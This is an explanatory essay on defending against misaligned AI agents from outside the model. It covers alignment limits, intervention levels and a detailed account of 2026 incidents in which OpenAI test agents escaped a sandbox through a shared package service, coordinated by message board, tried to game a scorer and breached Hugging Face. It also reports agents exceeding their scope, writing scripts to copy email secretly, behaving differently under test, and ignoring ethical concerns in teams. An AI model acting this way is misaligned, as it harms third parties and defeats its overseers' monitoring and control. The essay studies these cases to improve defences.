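# Managing misaligned AI agents from outside the model: resilience, monitoring and defensive deployment

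## What managing misaligned agents from outside the model means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an account. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent given the same question may open web pages, run a program, send an email and hand part of the job to a second agent. Firms use agents to write software, search records and buy goods, and much of that work involves systems that belong to someone else.

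Much AI safety work focuses on the model at an agent's core. A smaller body of work focuses on the people, services and institutions around agents, on the assumption that some agents will misbehave anyway. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, described this as a move from safe models to safe ecosystems. He used "ecosystem" to mean the institutions that deploy an AI system, the goals they pursue with it, the infrastructure that supports it, and its legal and social setting.

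### The basic terms

The phrase "outside the model" relies on a distinction between a model and a system. The model is the program that a company trains on data. The system is that model plus whatever engineers add to it, such as an interface, filters, tools and permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the terms this way. It is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, and its lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Thousands of agents at different firms can use the same model. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the firm that runs an agent for its own purposes is the operator, or deployer.

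Model-level alignment is training and testing meant to make one model behave as intended wherever it runs. A misaligned agent is one that acts against what its developer or operator intended, whether or not harm follows. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that the outcome doesn't show whether a system is misaligned, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. If people decide what was intended only after the damage, they can call almost any bad result unintended, and the word no longer explains anything. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. The intention therefore has to exist before the act, for instance in an instruction or a list of permissions.

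Researchers differ on whether a misaligned agent must in some sense know what it is doing. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) requires only that a model's goals, and so its behaviour, deviate from what developers or deployers intended. OpenAI's definition is similarly broad and covers behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Google DeepMind's *Risk Areas* uses a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system takes actions that it "knows the developer didn't intend". Anthropic's alignment researchers also look for this knowledge when they read records of an agent's work. They try to distinguish ordinary mistakes from cases in which the model understood the conflict with its operator and still pursued its own goal through an unauthorised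 channel.

The difference matters to a developer because a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds. It matters less to a firm whose records an agent has just accessed, because the intrusion is the same either way and the firm will rarely have the agent's written reasoning to examine. The broad definition is therefore more useful for measures that outsiders have to operate.

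### One act, several possible causes

An invented case helps distinguish misalignment from related problems. A furniture maker instructs its AI purchasing agent to order 400 sheets of birch plywood by Friday, below a set price. The timber merchant's ordering site blocks the order because one that large needs approval from an employee who is away until Monday. The agent then enters the merchant's customer records, which nobody had given it access to. It finds a larger customer's terms, places the order on those terms and tells the furniture maker that the plywood is on its way.

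Something close to this has happened. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises one in which a model received a routine request for earnings figures. The model used access credentials without authorisation, still failed to get the figures, then invented some and presented them as data from the source. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such conduct occurs.

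The agent's entry into the merchant's records is an unsanctioned action, meaning one that neither its operator nor the affected party authorised. But the same entry could have had quite different causes.

If the furniture maker's owner had told the agent to fetch the rival's terms, that would have been misuse. The agent would have been doing what its operator wanted, so better alignment with the operator would not have helped the merchant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned artificial general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

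An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists leaks of private data and unauthorised purchases as possible results. It makes more sense to treat hijacking as misuse by a third party than as misalignment, because a person supplied the aim and part of the remedy is to find that person. A hijacked agent does technically meet the definition of misalignment, since it acts against its operator's wishes.

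Misalignment also differs from ordinary malfunction. An example of malfunction would be the agent opening the customer records because the merchant's site had mislabelled them as a public price list. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls such cases mistakes and treats them as more tractable, because standard safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce them drastically when there is no adversary. It also distinguishes structural risks, where many agents together cause harm and no single one is at fault. For example, fifty purchasing agents reacting to one another's orders could empty the merchant's warehouse without any of them breaking a rule.

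The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws these boundaries differently. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The plywood case falls well short of that, since the furniture maker can switch its agent off at any time, though it first has to find out that it should.

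### Four levels at which to act

| Level | Who acts | What they act on | One measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Training and testing | Train the model to stop and report when a service refuses access |
| The operator's own system | The firm that runs the agent | Permissions, tools, logs | Least privilege: give the agent only the access that its task needs |
| The network of agents and services | Service providers, other operators, standards bodies | Dealings between an agent and the systems it meets | Agent identifier: a verifiable label that ties an agent's actions to a model, an operator and a responsible person |
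| Society | Governments, courts, industries, the public | Law, institutions, infrastructure | Shared reporting of incidents |

An ecosystem-level measure acts on the systems, institutions and other agents around a model rather than on the model itself. The network and society levels consist entirely of such measures. The Singapore Consensus sorts research differently, into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Societal resilience became its own pillar in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It includes both the infrastructure for identifying agents and the response to incidents. These are worth keeping apart because different people can act on them, and at different speeds. For example, a timber merchant can start turning away unidentified agents within an afternoon, while a legislature needs longer to pass a liability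 law.

### The plywood order at each level

The developer had the first chance to prevent the intrusion. With suitable training, the agent would have treated the merchant's refusal as final and told the furniture maker that the order must wait until Monday. Such training benefits every firm that uses the model. Tests before release might also have exposed the agent's tendency to work around refusals, although some frontier models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. The developer cannot easily detect the intrusion at the merchant's end or help the merchant recover, but it can retrain the model afterwards to protect merchants from later intrusions.

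Under least privilege, the furniture maker's agent would have been able only to reach a list of approved ordering pages and spend up to a limit. If that restriction held, the agent could not have opened the customer records, whatever the model's tendencies. The firm's logs would also have recorded each step, so an employee who read them could have stopped the agent and cancelled the order. But employees might not have read them, because the agent reported success at a good price, and operators have least reason to look closely at results they like.

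The merchant has that reason, and the network level gives it the means. If its site admitted only agents with an identifier, the merchant could have confined the furniture maker's agent to the ordering pages. Had the agent entered the records anyway, a trace with a name attached would have shortened the detection lag, which is the time between an unsanctioned action and its discovery by someone able to respond. The merchant would have known whom to call and could have warned other merchants. Under norm enforcement, in which agents refuse to deal with other agents that break a shared rule or fail to enforce it, the merchants' sales agents would have turned the purchasing agent away until its operator had fixed it.

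None of this works on an agent that arrives by a route where nobody asks for an identifier. The Singapore Consensus notes that compliance with identification norms is uneven, and that tools for monitoring agents as they run are still mostly confined to individual systems. Unlike training, though, an identifier is equally useful to the merchant whether the agent was misaligned, hijacked, faulty or following orders, because the merchant does not need to know which.

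Social measures can help both before and after an intrusion. The prospect of paying for the damage gives the furniture maker a reason to restrict its agent beforehand. Afterwards, a shared reporting system could reveal that the same agent had intruded on five other merchants, which none of them could discover alone and which the developer would very much want to know. The larger customer, whose private terms the agent read, could be notified and compensated. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller scheme of such measures, from avoiding harmful use to remedying its effects. These measures build societal resilience, which is the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms.

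The merchant could also have used AI to look for flaws in its records system, and might have repaired this one before any agent found it. This would be an example of defensive deployment, which means using capable AI systems to protect against harmful AI. Whether such tools help merchants more than intruders depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders.

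### Operator controls are the border case

Operator controls are limits that a developer or deployer places on its own agents, such as restricted permissions and isolation from the internet. In one sense they act from outside the model, because they leave it unchanged, but they operate within a single organisation, and researchers have not settled whether they count as outside measures. Bernardi and colleagues count filters on a model's inputs and outputs, along with safety training, among the interventions that modify its capabilities. The Singapore Consensus puts monitoring and intervention in a separate category. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* compares a misaligned model to a human insider, an employee who uses authorised access to do harm, and finds that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to misaligned models.

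The comparison with an employee is helpful. An organisation worried about insiders writes the access rules, keeps the logs and decides how much inconvenience to accept. The timber merchant has no say in any of that at the furniture maker. If the furniture maker's controls fail, the merchant may learn of it only from its own records.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. From then on, limiting the damage depended partly on what Hugging Face could detect and do, though it had neither built the agents nor set their task. Management from outside, in the full sense, starts when an agent reaches parties who did not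 build or deploy it. Those parties cannot adjust the operator's controls, but the controls still matter to them because they affect how many misaligned agents arrive.

### Three meanings of "alternative"

People sometimes describe outside measures as an "alternative" to alignment. That word can imply three different claims, and evidence for one may not do much to support the others.

The boldest claim is that outside measures replace alignment, which would require them to work even if developers made no progress on alignment at all. That is a lot to ask, because many outside measures themselves run on AI. Developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the Singapore Consensus lists ways of verifying that the overseers are trustworthy among its research priorities. A defence that relies on trustworthy AI still needs some alignment, since at least the defenders' own systems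 must behave as intended.

On the second reading, outside measures complement alignment, and each deals with harm that the other leaves. This standard is much easier to meet, since a measure that catches one intrusion in three is still worth having if it is cheap enough. This reading also accounts for the outside measures that help against misuse, where alignment with the operator does not protect the victim. Bernardi and colleagues compare this combination to climate policy, which both cuts emissions and prepares for the warming that will happen anyway.

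The third claim is that outside measures are a fallback for when alignment fails. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind that framework, asks what the "backup plan" is if a model's safeguards fail. It also calls resilience a complement to work on models. The two claims are compatible, but they set different tests. A fallback has to work in the cases where the first safeguards have already failed, so its average performance is a poor guide to its value. The main worry is correlated failure, in which several agents or safeguards fail together because of a shared cause. If the timber merchant's monitoring software ran on the same model as the purchasing agent, the flaw that led the agent to access the records might also lead the monitor to treat that access as normal.

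Most proponents hold the second or the third claim. Terren wants governance to look beyond the model, but he does not propose to stop making models safe. Even Großmann, who calls the pursuit of alignment "misguided", describes it as an important form of risk control and writes that it should complement political, institutional and societal interventions. He objects to the expectation that developers will one day solve alignment once and for all, and that society can put off its own preparations until they do.

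## The argument for not relying on the alignment of every model

The case for acting outside the model rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee that every model in use is aligned.
2. Agents that are each well aligned can still produce bad results together.
3. The harm that agents do passes through systems that other people can protect.
4. Extra effort outside the model now buys more safety than the same effort spent on alignment.

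Not everyone who has developed this argument accepts every part of it. The first three premises alone give good reason to want outside measures as a complement to alignment. Only the fourth, which is a claim about priorities, would justify moving money and researchers away from alignment, and it has the least evidence behind it. Even all four together would not show that developers can stop aligning their models.

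### Nobody can guarantee that every model is aligned

Großmann first argues that before anyone can guarantee that a model is aligned, they have to say what it should be aligned with. The candidates include a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and these can conflict. The furniture maker in the earlier example told its agent to buy plywood below a set price by Friday, but it also had an interest in staying on good terms with the timber merchant. Even after choosing a target, a developer must find out what people want and predict what an action will do. The target can also change, partly because of AI. If people get used to agents acting on their behalf, they may come to accept conduct they would once have objected to, so the technology changes the standard by which people judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

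This is a good objection to any promise that AI will be aligned with humanity, but a weaker one to narrower promises. People who disagree about much else can still agree that a purchasing agent should stay out of a merchant's customer records, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify targets like this.

Großmann then argues that a clear target would not be enough, because nobody could prove in general that a model meets it. Strictly verifying a model means proving that it behaves as specified on every possible input. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. He also cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that verification is undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation, so no procedure can return a correct yes or no every time. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of tests cannot generally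 certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

These worst-case results concern a procedure that would have to work for every possible system. They do not show whether or how often any particular model misbehaves, or that a restricted system is hard to check. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers still prove that particular programs stop. Großmann makes the same qualification. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Its guarantees would hold only as far as the specification and the model of the world were accurate, and that accuracy is easier to achieve for an agent confined to a dozen ordering pages than for one with access to the whole internet.

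The same mathematics also limits outside defences. Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, nobody can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This limit applies to the merchant's monitoring software as well as the developer's. The proofs therefore rule out a universal certificate of alignment, but they are not a reason to prefer one level of defence over another.

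Großmann cites experiments on actual models in which deceptive strategies survived three kinds of further training, and others in which models that had learned about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that test scores can overstate safety. Even a low failure rate produces many failures when agents are used at scale. Suppose that agents carry out ten million tasks a day and take a harmful unsanctioned action in one task per million. That rate would be impressive for a single agent, but there would still be ten such actions to deal with every day.

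There is good reason to concentrate alignment work at the few developers that make the most capable models, since weaker models can do less damage. A serious objection is therefore that aligning those few models would cover most of the danger, so nobody needs to align every model. But this assumes that these developers will succeed. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both developers of this kind. Developers also lose much of their influence over a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Research that Großmann cites found that others can remove the safety training from such models relatively easily.

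In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A plan that depends on three or four companies getting alignment right has the same weakness.

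### Well-aligned agents can still produce bad results together

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a system can be misaligned even when every part of it is aligned. One of his main pieces of evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared how a single agent and a team of agents running on the same model handled the same tasks. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested Anthropic's Claude models.

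In ten of the twelve tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a plan to raise profits or cut costs, and a team of managers, specialists and interns worked on it by email. The researchers based each scenario on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so each had a tempting solution that a regulator had already alleged to be unlawful. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow its market presence and profit margins. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, had pursued that aim through discriminatory lending and faced a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

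The other two tasks went to software teams, each with a project manager that divided the work and coding agents that approved one another's changes. One team built a news recommender from a set of articles in which misinformation tended to attract more views. The other wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

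An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's constitution, the set of principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers' "ethics score" therefore measures obedience to the developer's own standard. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the code and counted the misinformation it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

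With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on the grader's scale of 1 to 7. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earn a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, but excluding them still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human annotators then rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotators were crowdworkers, so their ratings are a check against ordinary moral judgement rather than specialist judgement.

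The agents' work records suggest how the difference arose. When a manager split up a task, the agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering the ethical problem because their instructions didn't mention it. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. The plywood order could go wrong in the same way if one agent looked for the best terms and a second placed the order, because the second agent would receive a price with no sign of where it came from.

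The researchers then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the ethics gap between single agents and teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

These figures support the best objection to the premise. A better-trained model nearly removes the gap in two of the three settings, so the bad behaviour of teams may largely be individual misalignment that only becomes visible in a team. If so, the remedy would be more training. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The objection doesn't fully succeed, because in the news task Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, which left the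 gap unchanged. Shen and colleagues also found no comparable gap for OpenAI's GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. The study shows that alignment can fail to carry over from one agent to a team, so developers have to test teams separately, but it doesn't show that this failure is usual.

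Competition between agents with different owners can also undo the good behaviour of individual agents. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred fishing captains who hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and come home with a full catch, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. Bariach and Law fear that AI agents will face the same incentives in an environment with no fines or reputations. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by aligning each agent individually.

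The harm in this story begins with the ten captains who ignored the warning, so it is better evidence that good behaviour may not last in a mixed population without enforcement than that well-aligned agents can do damage together. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe agents, since an ecosystem with more of them is more likely to be safe. In *Who governs the swarm?*, the complexity scientist Baronchelli (2026) similarly thinks it still matters whether a single model behaves well, but that this question is "the wrong size" for a world in which agents jointly set prices and decide which applications reach a shortlist.

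### Harm passes through systems that others can protect

Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version of this premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. A model could avoid all phishing only by refusing to write emails. But an email scanner can check the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use a model's output.

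The essay is about misuse and says that its argument applies less strongly to other failures. Half of the argument still applies to misaligned agents. A model that writes a phishing email lacks the information to recognise the harm, but a misaligned agent may have all the information it needs and proceed anyway. The merchant had already refused the plywood agent, for example. The case for defences outside the model still holds, because the customer records were on the merchant's server, where the merchant could protect them. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) sensibly argues that the best place to intervene varies from case to case, and that blanket statements in favour of intervening inside or outside the model do not help.

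In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended the idea into a general view of AI. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, described it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They cited as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These curbs work whether or not anyone has fixed the trading programs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* makes the same point about banks, which use limits and audit flags to catch fraud that an honest but deceived teller has let through.

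A bank, though, pays for safeguards that save its own money, while the timber merchant would be paying to protect itself from somebody else's agent. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in a 2024 essay that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They argued that developers should bear part of that cost, and that the law at the time had no way to make them do so.

The main objection to the premise is that outside defences may create what economists call moral hazard, by reducing the pressure on developers to align their models. If merchants, email providers and governments contain most of the damage, developers will face fewer angry customers and less bad press, and they may spend less on preventing failures.

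With the earlier figures of ten intrusions a day and outside defences that stop nine out of ten, developers would have to let their failure rate rise more than tenfold before society was worse off than with no defences at all. That is reassuring for common failures, but the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. A developer that relaxes might also allow more of the rare failures that outside defences cannot stop, and a much smaller increase in those could outweigh the benefit.

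Trust in a model's alignment can also lead people to neglect protections outside the model. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that when a company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, software developers take this as permission to leave out security controls. It gives no figures, but this effect is as plausible as the reverse. The merchant's records should still be locked, but the risk that each layer of protection becomes an excuse for neglecting the other is a reason to make companies pay for the harm their agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for their agents' actions.

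### Whether extra effort buys more outside the model

In the same 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan judge that additional investment in control is more likely to be effective than additional investment in alignment, given what is already in place. By control they mean security for AI agents. Their main reason is that companies had neglected measures that were already available. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They want investment in better control methods, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changing companies so that staff use those tools.

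Most of this would happen inside AI companies, outside the model but within the operator controls that the previous section treated as a border case. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about control, a timber merchant or a government might not get the same return. They make a separate case for wider measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on government intervention. They argue that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking, and because rules are easier to justify imposing on AI companies than on society at large. An area that governments have neglected may offer cheap improvements, but spending there may also achieve little if the governments involved are as sclerotic as Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is.

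Kapoor and Narayanan have revised some of the views behind their judgement. In 2025 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that the benefits and risks of AI arise primarily from deployment rather than development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say that they underplayed how uneven AI capabilities are across fields, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

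Companies that have neglected precautions could easily make large safety gains, but a strategy that depends on their care is unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that one of their main predictions, that dangerous behaviour would emerge gradually, held up. The agents of 2026 attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This may not be true of much more capable agents.

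In a simple model, the expected loss from misaligned agents is N × p × q × L, where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful in any one task, q is the chance that defences outside the AI model fail to stop it, and L is the average loss when they fail. Halving p reduces the loss exactly as much as halving q, so the claim about priorities holds only if the next million pounds would cut q by a larger percentage than p.

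Nobody has measured this. Researchers would have to estimate p in ordinary use, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and q from attempts that victims often do not notice. Correlated failures would make q even harder to estimate, because defences that reliably stop human intruders might miss an agent that shares a flaw with the monitor. Outside measures such as locking a database have the advantage of also stopping human criminals, but each merchant has to lock its own database, whereas one round of retraining to improve alignment reaches every firm that uses the model.

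Without measurements, informed people reach opposite conclusions. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* favors alignment and expresses doubt that numerical tests are the main source of progress in either field. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that control research addresses only a small part of the existential risk, because it does not aim to work on more powerful AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, rejects the thesis that control without alignment is sufficient. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to abandon alignment, but it does not settle where to spend the next million, because a measure that is insufficient on its own can still be the best one to fund next.

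### The incidents of 2026 as a failure of alignment first

Kapoor and Narayanan describe how two communities interpreted the same events. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies that had failed to take basic precautions, while much of the AI safety community saw an alignment crisis that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly.

The best evidence for the second reading is what the agents wrote as they worked. Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the Hugging Face attack a "misalignment incident". Agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One noted that it was "outside intended scope" but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. On this reading, stronger isolation would have contained the agents but left them just as ready to leave, and nobody would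 have noticed until some other barrier failed.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller case, in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, a filter on outgoing email would not have removed the cause, which every copy of the model might share. An attempt to make the model safer in one respect would also have made it less safe in another, which would support the claim that nobody can guarantee alignment.

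Some researchers see the incidents as an early sign of a problem that outside measures can't solve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in the same article how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. David Krueger, a safety researcher whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium, told CBS News in *What is an "AI swarm"* that OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails for the test, and compared this to taking the handcuffs off prisoners. His comparison also supports the security practitioners, since it implies that the guardrails had some effect.

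Critics of interpreting the behavior as misalignment emphasize those missing guardrails. An essay in Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment an incoherent concept and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. But the same essay explains that training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, and that the agents then applied what they had learned to new situations, which alignment researchers would call misalignment. The disagreement is partly about what counts as misalignment and partly about whether tendencies that appear in a test will matter in a released product.

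The Hugging Face attack required agents that were willing to leave their test environment and an environment they could get out of. Fixing either would probably have prevented it, but the two fixes protect against different future incidents. A stronger test environment protects outsiders from the agents that OpenAI runs inside it, while better training protects them wherever anyone uses the model. That protection depends on the training having worked, which the merchant has no way to check.

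## The incidents of 2026: who noticed, how long it took and what stopped the agents

The timber merchant cannot check how another firm trains its AI, so it depends on somebody noticing an intrusion early enough to act. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice. The July breach of Hugging Face is by far the best documented, because the victim, the operator and a team of outside investigators each published an account.

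### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. The other was a research model, trained to be highly persistent, that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access.

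Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for another way to get a passing score.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices.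 They attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but attacked Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Hugging Face could hardly have predicted the attack, since the agents targeted it for what they imagined it might hold.

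Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) reported that they did not know they were hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may well be true. METR found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were rare, and ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did.

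### OpenAI had warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as an account of missed signals, and the report's timeline supports this description.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

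The agents' activity then grew so heavy that the service crashed late on 4 July. This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service with some of the weaknesses closed, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was. The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight.

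OpenAI noticed part of the June intrusion within about a day, on 27 June, but did not discover the takeover of the service until 5 July, eight days later. The scanning counts as detected on 27 June because the on-call staff could have stopped the test that day. They knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the service to reach other parts of the network, but they let the test run. A measure of defences that stops at the first alert would count this as a success, even though the breach of Hugging Face came two weeks later.

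OpenAI uses AI systems to check the reasoning that its agents write as they work for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. Before the breach, this monitoring concentrated on agents that wrote code for OpenAI's own staff, and research tests lacked it. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI's estimate is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made it after improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, and no outsider has confirmed it. METR did not examine how effective the safeguards were. An earlier alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded to it better than it did to the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which addresses that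 weakness more directly than another monitor would.

### Hugging Face found the intrusion first

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users, on Saturday 11 July. They used login credentials already exposed on the internet and exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. Once they could run commands on one server, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

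Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts the company's security signals. The system connected several related signals, none of which revealed the agents on its own. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, about two days after they got in. Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's later timeline on his blog, puts the first recovered action about four days before the cutoff, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing on other companies' systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

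On 16 July Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,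 companies say* reported.

Accounts give different dates for OpenAI's detection because they refer to different events. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, which was eight, nine and ten days after the agents' entry on 11 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the breach and concerned earlier activity, so they should be counted separately.

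Outside detection worked better in this case. Hugging Face found the intrusion about six days before OpenAI's alert, even though it had never seen the agents' instructions or reasoning. OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security engineers and an AI system monitoring its logs. A company without these defences would probably have taken longer to notice the intrusion, and might never have noticed it.

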